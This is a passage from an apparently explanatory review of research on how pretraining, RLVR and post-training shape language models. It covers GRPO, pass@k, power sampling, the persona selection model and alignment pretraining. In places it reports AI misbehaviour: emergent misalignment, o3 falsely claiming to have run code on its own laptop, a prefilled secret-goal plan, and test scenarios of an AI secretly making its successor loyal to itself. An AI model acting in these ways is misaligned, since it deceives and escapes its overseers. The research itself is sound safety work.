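### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

The evidence supports the version of the superficial alignment hypothesis that Vergara-Browne and colleagues define. A program of a few hundred bytes can make a pretrained model good at school arithmetic or translation, whereas the best GSM8K score they got from a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B was 1.1%, whatever the program's length. However, they tested only a few tasks and have no estimate of how long a program would need to be without any model.

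The claim that a small set of examples brings a model to its best performance holds only for style and format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own curves keep rising with longer programs. They treat Raghavendra and colleagues' power law as compatible with their definition, because a higher target score may need a longer program. This is fair, but it means they have given up the most easily tested part of the original hypothesis.

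Their measure can't show whether post-training teaches only style, because it measures a program's length and not its contents. The sentence about Miley Cyrus in the news dataset is about 150 characters long. A hundred such sentences come to 15 kilobytes before compression, so the 151-kilobyte program could hold the whole dataset ten times over. A short program can therefore contain new knowledge, and Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a model can learn some from fine-tuning. So not all knowledge comes from pretraining, though it remains plausible that almost all of it does.

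None of this work supports the idea that a small dataset is enough to make a model safe. A task's score is an average over typical inputs, so a model can score highly even if it behaves very badly on a few of them. LIMA, for example, gave mostly good answers but still helped with a request to drug a dog.

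## Reinforcement learning and the limits set by the base model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it on responses that someone else wrote. A model trained with RLVR can therefore only build on solutions that it manages to produce. Some researchers think this limits RLVR to making a model more reliable at what its base model could already do, while others think it can teach new abilities.

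### One training step

Most studies of RLVR use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). At each step, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16, and a program checks the final answers. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write this comparison, known as the advantage, as

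$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σᵣ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For each attempt, the algorithm then works out the change in the weights that would raise the attempt's log-probability fastest. It multiplies this change by the attempt's advantage and adds up the results for the whole group. Attempts with a positive advantage therefore become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

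Suppose four of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

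Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the opening words and layout of a successful attempt become more likely along with its mathematics, whether or not they helped.

### What training can reach in theory

Many recipes also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is the one behind DPO, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone, before rescaling everything to add up to 1. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p, the ideal trained model solves it with probability

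$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

For β = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. With a success rate of 2%, the numerator is 2.97 and the denominator is 3.95, so the rate becomes about 75%. The table also shows how often a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success for training to reinforce.

| Success rate before training | Ideal success rate afterwards | Groups of 16 with a success |
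|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 0.0016% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column depends heavily on β. The main experiments in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used a β of 0.05, which gives a multiplier of about 485 million, enough to make even a one-in-a-million success almost certain. The formula applies only loosely to GRPO, which rescales the rewards, but it suggests that the penalty is often not what stops a model from learning rare solutions.

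The limit shown in the last column doesn't depend on β and is usually the more serious one. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a success to reinforce. A language model gives no text a probability of exactly zero, so a success rate of "zero" means successes are too rare to appear during training.

The formula treats each problem separately, but updating a real model on one problem also changes its answers to others. Training on easy problems could make the model more likely to solve a harder one for the first time, and further training could then reinforce that success. Much of the disagreement over RLVR is about how far this process can go.

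The formula also multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same number, so it predicts no loss of variety among them. In practice, trained models do give less varied responses, probably because they are trained on small samples, in which the most common kind of correct response is reinforced most often.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that RLVR only amplifies existing ability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The trained models were much better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models often caught up. The range of problems a model could solve at all often narrowed as training went on. The base models could already produce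 the reasoning found in the trained models' answers. Six RLVR algorithms performed about equally well. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

Other researchers have since seen the same pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On a single attempt, the trained model solved 19.8% of the problems and the base model 10.3%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 51.9% and the base model 43.3%, and with 256 both solved about 61%.

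However, a base model can catch up at 256 attempts even if it rarely solves a problem on any single attempt. A model that solves each problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@256 of 99.4%, almost the same as a model that never fails, but it would be useless to someone who needs an answer and can't check it. So these results are evidence about where a trained model's solutions come from, and they don't mean that RLVR achieves little.

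Outsiders can rarely trace the amplified behaviour back to the pretraining data, because most developers don't publish it. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on general mathematical text mixed with varying amounts of question-and-answer data. Reinforcement learning amplified one of the answer formats that a model had learned from this mix and suppressed the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the surviving format may not be the one that works best. RL on GSM8K also raised scores on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on AIME, so the models had evidently learned more than the answers to particular questions.

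In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 sampled attempts at each problem, the model from before this training solved all 29 at least once. This is not very surprising, because "wrong" meant only that the model failed when it always chose the most likely token. With sampling, a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time, so 64 attempts were very likely to include a success. The problems are also easy for a model specialised in mathematics.

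In other experiments, Du and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and scored each answer in two ways. The strict score required a correct answer inside the tags used in training, while the lenient score counted correct answers in any format. A short training run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of answers with tags from 9% to 53%, but the lenient score changed much less. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model putting its answers inside the tags.

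They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. The features that training had strengthened mostly concerned arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the start of new steps. Adding them artificially to the untrained model raised its strict score to 19.2%, about as much as reinforcement learning had. After a further 2,000 training steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the model's reasoning, but more slowly than it improved the format. These results all come from small Qwen models, and a model that already used the right format would not have had the easy gain from learning it.

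### Sampling as a substitute for training

If RLVR only concentrates probability on responses that the base model already favours, the same effect should be possible without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this with power sampling, which draws whole responses in proportion to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability of a response and α is 4. A response that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely. This is the KL-regularised optimum for β = 1/3 if the reward is the logarithm of p(y). The method does not check whether any answer is correct.

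Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which is the usual way to make a model more predictable and sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose that a response can start with A or B. A leads to a single continuation with a probability of 44%, while B leads to two with 28% each. Lowering the temperature favours B, whose total is 56%. With α = 2, power sampling compares 0.44² with 0.28² + 0.28², or 0.194 with 0.157, and favours A. It therefore favours openings that lead to one very likely solution over those that lead to several less likely ones.

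Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du's sampler instead writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and compares the likelihoods to decide whether to keep the new version. It does this repeatedly as the text grows, which takes almost nine times as many tokens as normal sampling. They compared it with GRPO training on problems from MATH. The percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were:

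| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Lowering the temperature alone achieved two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500, and power sampling achieved 87% of it. Power sampling did better than GRPO when both were allowed many attempts, because its answers stayed more varied.

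Their most dramatic result is weaker evidence. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 73.2% on HumanEval with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO. But the original model had scored 21.3%, so GRPO had made it worse at programming. The model is also instruction-tuned, so the result isn't about a base model.

Power sampling worked less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, and it never did meaningfully better than choosing the most likely token each time. For the smaller model, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. On MATH-500, power sampling helped, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL for the three base models they tested. Their figures are lower than Karan and Du's partly because they measured the gain from a base model already sampling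 at a fairly low temperature.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out which of the RL model's choices mattered. They ran the base model and the RL model side by side, using the RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token and sampling from the base model everywhere else. This hybrid recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain on AIME, although the RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

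The RL model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do so recovered 35% of the gain. Later word choices contributed more, but simple rules couldn't reproduce them. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before checking its work. The base model's score fell from 10.0% to 4.5% when it was forced to write "Wait" where the RL model tended to. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

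This resembles the earlier finding that post-training changes only a small share of tokens, and the same caution applies, because four per cent of a typical hybrid answer is about 250 tokens, and each affects everything that follows. When the researchers used the base model's most likely token at those positions, after the same opening, they got 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the hybrid. Reinforcement learning had therefore done more than strengthen the base model's existing tendencies, since it made some tokens likely that the base model rarely produces.

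The hybrid also retained more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than either model alone, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. This result suggests that a trained model can lose its lead over many attempts because it has become less varied, even though it has learned something useful. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created solutions the base model could never find.

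### Lucky guesses

Some of the base models' success at large k may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A model's chance of a lucky answer may be higher than that, because a half-finished solution can rule out many of the possibilities. A model that gives more varied answers also has more chances to be lucky. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers and the RL model gave 8.0.

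Yue and colleagues were aware of this problem and checked the reasoning behind some of the successes, as Qu advises. Another approach is to count an attempt as a success only if its reasoning is correct as well as its answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR encourages correct reasoning in base models, and Cai and colleagues attribute this more optimistic conclusion to measures that take the reasoning into account.

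But lucky guesses can't explain all of these results. In the arithmetic-story experiments described earlier, a solution counted only if every step was correct, and reinforcement learning still raised pass@128 only when the stories were harder than those in pretraining. Correcting for luck would probably help the RL-trained models, because they make fewer different guesses. So the objection is stronger against the claim that RLVR narrows what a model can solve than against the claim that most of its gains come from making existing solutions reliable.

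Guessing also affects training, because a success rate above zero is only useful if the successes come from reasoning that will work again. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, every problem had one of 11 possible answers, so a guess was right 9% of the time. One of their models scored about 11% on a kind of problem that it had no good method for, and reinforcement learning didn't raise its score. At 11%, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 60% of the time, so the model received plenty of rewards. But if most of them came from lucky guesses, training had no method to reinforce.

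### Evidence for new abilities

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from artificial tasks in which researchers know what the model learned beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on individual functions such as f and g, but never on the two combined. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to work out f(g(x)) and could then use this skill in new settings. In Qu's interpretation, the model already had the component skills but hadn't combined them.

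Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They wrote modular arithmetic problems with abstract symbols in place of numbers, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Some problems had several parts, with the answer to each part needed for the next. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve problems with three to five parts if the SFT data had included two-part problems, but it made no difference if the data had contained only one-part problems, even though the model could do each part. They acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

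In these experiments, RL improved the models' methods when the problems were longer than those in the SFT data, but not when they were equally hard. One model had learned only to work backwards from the result. On problems with six to nine steps that suited this method, RL on problems of the same length raised its score from 39% to 96%, whereas RL on problems with two to five steps lowered it from 39% to 26%.

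Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. This fits Du and colleagues' experiment, in which format improved mostly early in training and reasoning took much longer to improve. If longer training does help, studies with short training runs may underestimate what reinforcement learning can do.

The order of the training stages could also matter. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining. According to Qu, they found substantial improvements even at fairly early checkpoints. The usual sequence of SFT then RL tended to make the model's answers more alike, while RL alone improved results on both single attempts and pass@k at higher k. Some of the narrowing that researchers attribute to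 RL might therefore depend on the SFT before it. But SFT can't always be the reason, because Zhang and colleagues used none and their RL model still lost its lead at 256 attempts. However, they started from a finished base model, whose midtraining may have included much the same material as SFT.

A more practical approach is to help the model with the problems it can't solve. Cai and colleagues, whose study appeared in June 2026, start from the fact that a group of failed attempts has no effect on training. Their method repeats three steps:

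1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the first model can do, ten that it rarely solves and ten that it never does. The researchers fine-tune the first model on these solutions.
3. The model goes through GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough to yield some successes.

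After three rounds with each of five models, the average pass@256 on three mathematics tests was 9.8 points higher than before training, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This large difference isn't evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because Yue and colleagues had already found that solutions from a stronger model can expand what a model can do. Cai and colleagues show that very few such solutions may be enough when RL follows.

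Their starting scores are also oddly low. They report that Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH500 problems on a single attempt before training, while Karan and Du measured 49.8% for the same model and test. Qwen3-8B started at 20.3%, although Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for its base version. Such large gaps may mean that the models ran out of tokens or wrote answers that the grader couldn't read. If so, part of the gain may again have come from learning the format. This would matter less at 256 attempts than at one, but it could still affect the AIME results, where the starting models solved few problems even with 256 attempts.

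### The same training on different base models

Reinforcement learning can have very different effects on two base models that seem equally good. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared Qwen and Llama models and identified four habits associated with successful RL: checking results (verification), giving up on an approach that isn't working (backtracking), dividing a problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the desired result. Models without these habits improved less under the same training.

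Gandhi and colleagues also found that continued pretraining on text rich in these habits made later reinforcement learning much more effective. This agrees with the OctoThinker results for Llama. It also helps explain why forcing a model to write "Wait" did so much harm. The useful habit is to stop and check when something may be wrong, but a fixed rule interrupts the model whether or not there is anything to check.

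Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed the same dependence on earlier training with full control over what the model had learned. Their modular arithmetic problems came in two kinds. In one, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number, which is easiest to do forwards. In the other, it had to recover an unknown number from the result, which is easiest to do backwards. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of the two for both kinds of problem. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to all three. The percentages of correct answers on problems with six to nine steps were:

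| Solutions in the SFT data | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

Before RL, the mixed model chose between the two methods at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to use the forward method on one kind of problem and the backward method on the other. The other two models never developed the method they lacked. The forward-only model scored highest before RL but barely improved, so these initial scores were a poor guide to which model to train.

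In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Random rewards don't indicate which attempts are right, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. One explanation is that any reinforcement learning of this kind strengthens habits from pretraining that happen to be useful. Another is contamination with test questions, which Ettinger and colleagues suggested. In either case, an improvement in a Qwen model isn't enough to show that the rewards taught it anything.

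Yet most of the experiments described here used Qwen models. Karan and Du, Du and colleagues, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all relied mainly on them. Zhang and colleagues also tested one Llama model, but only on MATH-500. Training a copy of the model with random rewards is a simple check, but comparing results across several families of base model is better.

### Three kinds of starting point

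Qu argues that researchers have reached different conclusions because they started from models in different states, and that nobody can say what reinforcement learning does without knowing what the model could do beforehand. Two measurements describe this state for a given task. One is how often the model already produces complete solutions, and the other is whether it can carry out each of the necessary steps when asked to do only that step. Together they give three regimes:

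- In the **amplification** regime, the model can do the steps and sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes these more reliable, and pass@k at large k changes little. Yue and colleagues' results fit here.
- In the **composition-limited** regime, the model can do the steps but almost never combines them correctly. RL may teach it to, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, if it finds a few successes to start from.
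- In the **acquisition-limited** regime, the model can't do some of the steps. It probably needs more midtraining, SFT or distillation first.

To test this, Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 27415 gives first 74152 and then 04152. Each problem required two to four operations, and an attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate string was right, which practically rules out guessing. Qu gave three small models different amounts of practice before the same reinforcement learning. Their success rates on a single attempt, in per cent, before and after RL were:

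| Practice before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The third row may explain why Yuan et al. and Krishnamurthy et al. disagree. All three models could do F and G almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them, because of the few early successes described above. Whether RL teaches a model to combine skills may depend on whether such successes happen to occur early in training.

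The second row fits the framework less well. These models had seen G only within combinations and almost always failed when asked to do G alone. By Qu's measurements they lacked a necessary step, yet they improved. They must have been able to do G in some contexts, so testing each step separately can miss abilities. Qu concedes that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the steps predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. In these results, whether a model improved depended on whether it achieved a first success.

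RL also let these models solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts. For Qwen3-1.7B with 100 combinations, pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%. After training, its score on one attempt (45.2%) was almost as high as on 64, so it solved nearly half of the problems almost every time and the rest almost never. Such a model has few rare successes left to reinforce, so more training on the same problems would probably help little.

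The tasks are artificial, and the largest of the three models has only 1.7 billion weights. Real mathematics has no agreed list of steps, and a problem often has several good solutions that require different skills. For such problems, Qu proposes giving the model the beginning of a known solution and measuring how often it finishes. A model that succeeds much more often with this help probably has the skills but can't combine them unaided. Nobody has yet used the framework to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics or programming.

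## How pretraining shapes the character of the finished model

A base model affects the character of the models made from it, as well as which problems they can solve. Its training text shows how people, fictional characters and AI systems behave, and the finished assistant's character may come largely from these examples. Researchers have proposed an explanation of how this happens, and have tested whether changing the training text improves the assistant. The changes improve results on simple tests, but the evidence from realistic tests is much weaker.

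### One character among many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic and say that others had the idea first. They argue that a model can't predict a novel or a forum discussion well without representing what each speaker wants, believes and is likely to do. In their view, pretraining therefore produces many characters, or personas, and post-training changes how likely each is to be the Assistant, the character users mostly deal with.

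In this account, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. The strictest version, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule. After training on a response y to a prompt x, the probability that the speaker is character c becomes

$$P(c\mid x,y) = \frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

where P(c) is the probability before training and the sum runs over all possible characters. One of their examples is a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. Suppose the base model gives a 1% chance that the speaker is from the 19th century. Such a speaker uses the archaic name half the time, and a modern speaker uses it once in a thousand times. A single training example then raises the probability of a 19th-century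 speaker to 83%, and a second raises it above 99.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how training on one narrow subject could change answers on others.

The formula also suggests why the wording of a training prompt matters. Training a model on insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. This doesn't happen if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. A well-meaning programmer would agree to that request as readily as a malicious one, so the insecure code is no longer evidence of malice.

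### Evidence from training, behaviour and internal activity

Marks and colleagues draw on three kinds of evidence. The first is how models generalise from their training, as in the bird example. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A description of a character can therefore change a model's behaviour without demonstrations, which matters because pretraining data contain many descriptions of AI systems.

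The second kind of evidence is behaviour that developers are unlikely to have trained for. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI takeover. The opening words already implied a secret goal, so this shows only where the model got the goal's content, not that it had one.

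The third kind comes from models' internal activity. Sparse autoencoders fitted to a base model usually still work on its post-trained version, so the two models seem to share most of their concepts. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

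The internal evidence is probably the strongest, though Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find inherited features more easily than new ones. The behavioural evidence is harder to assess. Models also make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to limited ability, much as an author who gets a fact wrong may have a character repeat the mistake. That is plausible, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour is explained as poor simulation, very little behaviour could count against it.

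### Predictions and open questions

If the account is right, dangerous behaviour in AI assistants should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Auditors could then look for these traits with tools developed on human writing. Before rewarding a response, developers should also consider what sort of character would give it. For example, to keep a model's instructions confidential, they should train it to say that it can't reveal them, because training it to say that it doesn't know them would favour a character who lies.

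Marks and colleagues also recommend adding examples of admirable AI systems to the training data. They think this matters most for traits that few characters in fiction have, such as comfort with being switched off.

Researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. On one view, the underlying network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant, a role it could abandon. On the opposite view, the network has no goals and runs the character much as an operating system runs a program. Other views fall in between. For example, post-training for user engagement might produce a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character keeps the user talking, even if none of the characters has that aim.

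The evidence is mixed. Outside the chat format, post-trained models usually continue text as a base model would. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a programming notebook and completed the file. A network that was constantly pursuing goals of its own would probably show some sign of it here.

In another test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the model had to do. One was a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and the other was a plan to poison a city's water supply. When the model had to continue the user's message with the result of the flip, it chose the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's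 preferences had evidently affected what the model wrote for the user.

Heavier post-training could also make the account less accurate. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona, as it did in programs that learned to play Go from random weights. Using more of it gives a language model more opportunity to develop similar behaviour. Marks and colleagues had the impression, without measuring it, that the account didn't become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They think it could become much less useful in future.

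### Teaching the difference between good and bad text

Developers could try to influence a model's character before post-training begins. Korbak, Shi and colleagues began this line of work in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of output: offensive language, personal information and Python code that breaks the usual style rules. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text.

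Conditional training, the most successful of the researchers' five methods, put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line according to its score. The model learned from all the text, and the researchers then started its output with the "good" marker. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little effect on most other abilities. Removing bad documents also worked well, but for personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method.

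Korbak and colleagues found that using the markers throughout pretraining worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with markers on the last half or tenth of the text. For personal information, an automated attacker needed ten rounds to make the model trained with markers throughout do as badly as a fine-tuned one did after one. But the attacker was still making progress after ten rounds, so the model was far from secure. That model had also trained on more marked text, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of starting early from that of using more feedback.

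In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues took the idea much further with models of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a Llama model rewrite the moderately harmful ones. A page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. The Llama model turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons. The researchers also scattered a warning token through unsafe passages. When the finished model generated text, a search procedure discarded the continuations most likely to lead to that token.

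After safety training and further fine-tuning on school arithmetic, a model pretrained on the raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Adding the rewritten pages reduced this to 33.6%, then adding the refusals reduced it to 25.1% and the moral lessons to 20.0%. With the warning token and the search procedure as well, it fell to 8.4%.

Training on only the safest pages made the model worse, at 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model needs to encounter harmful material to learn how to respond to it. As in the earlier study, though, the improved models were trained on far more safety data in total. The refusal dialogues also resemble the safety examples that developers use in post-training, although the team replaced the labels User and Assistant with personal names or occupations. Part of the method is therefore to move that kind of data into pretraining.

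### Self-fulfilling misalignment

A base model's training text includes science fiction about murderous machines and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model that learns from such text that AI systems behave badly may behave badly itself when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

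The paper examines the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when prompted to act as a given character. In the formula above, this corresponds to P(c), the probabilities of the possible characters before post-training.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model used ordinary data. For another, the team removed text about AI and about hostile non-human intelligences, using lists of terms that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

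The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but Tice and colleagues held out the textbook questions and made no documents for them. The base models chose the misaligned action this often, in per cent:

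| Training data | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misalignment documents added | 51 | 40 |
| Alignment documents added | 9 | 6 |

The alignment documents helped a lot, and the benefit extended to questions that had no matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect a failure to understand the questions. The misalignment documents raised this to 51%, no different from guessing, and had no effect on the held-out questions. The best evidence that ordinary text about AI is harmful is that removing it helped, though the filter also slightly changed the rest of the data.

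The held-out questions were also similar to the others, since the same model wrote both sets in the same format and about similar risks. Tice and colleagues got much worse results when they tried other kinds of positive documents in midtraining, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion. They suggest that such stories contain little information about AI behaviour for their length, or that a 6.9-billion-weight model can't generalise from them to high-stakes choices. This weakens the case for providing good role models through fiction, at least for small models.

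### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, based on the data for Olmo 3. When a system prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the alignment documents still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did, 9% of the time compared with 34%.

Post-training made the model trained on alignment documents slightly worse on the test of deception and power-seeking, probably because the safety examples used in post-training mostly covered toxic language and requests for dangerous help. The results therefore don't show how alignment documents would compare with post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking.

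Developers may not need to add the alignment documents from the start. Some versions received them only in midtraining, with about 500 million tokens instead of 5.5 billion, and others in a short extra stage afterwards. Before post-training, late documents had a larger effect than documents spread throughout. When text about AI was removed from the rest of the data, the model given alignment documents only in midtraining chose the misaligned action on 2.3% of article questions, compared with 4.2% for the model given them throughout. After post-training, the order reversed for models trained on unfiltered data. The model given documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, slightly less than the 15.2% for the model given a tenth as many documents in the extra stage.

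Adding the alignment documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but some individual scores fell considerably. When the documents were included throughout training, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. When they were added only late in training, the MMLU score fell from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much of these drops is due to chance.

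### How bad examples might help

Before post-training, the model given misalignment documents throughout training was the most misaligned of the four. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, with or without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. As expected, base models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic text, but they were also better at recognising it.

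Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i}\, |v_i\cdot v_j|$$

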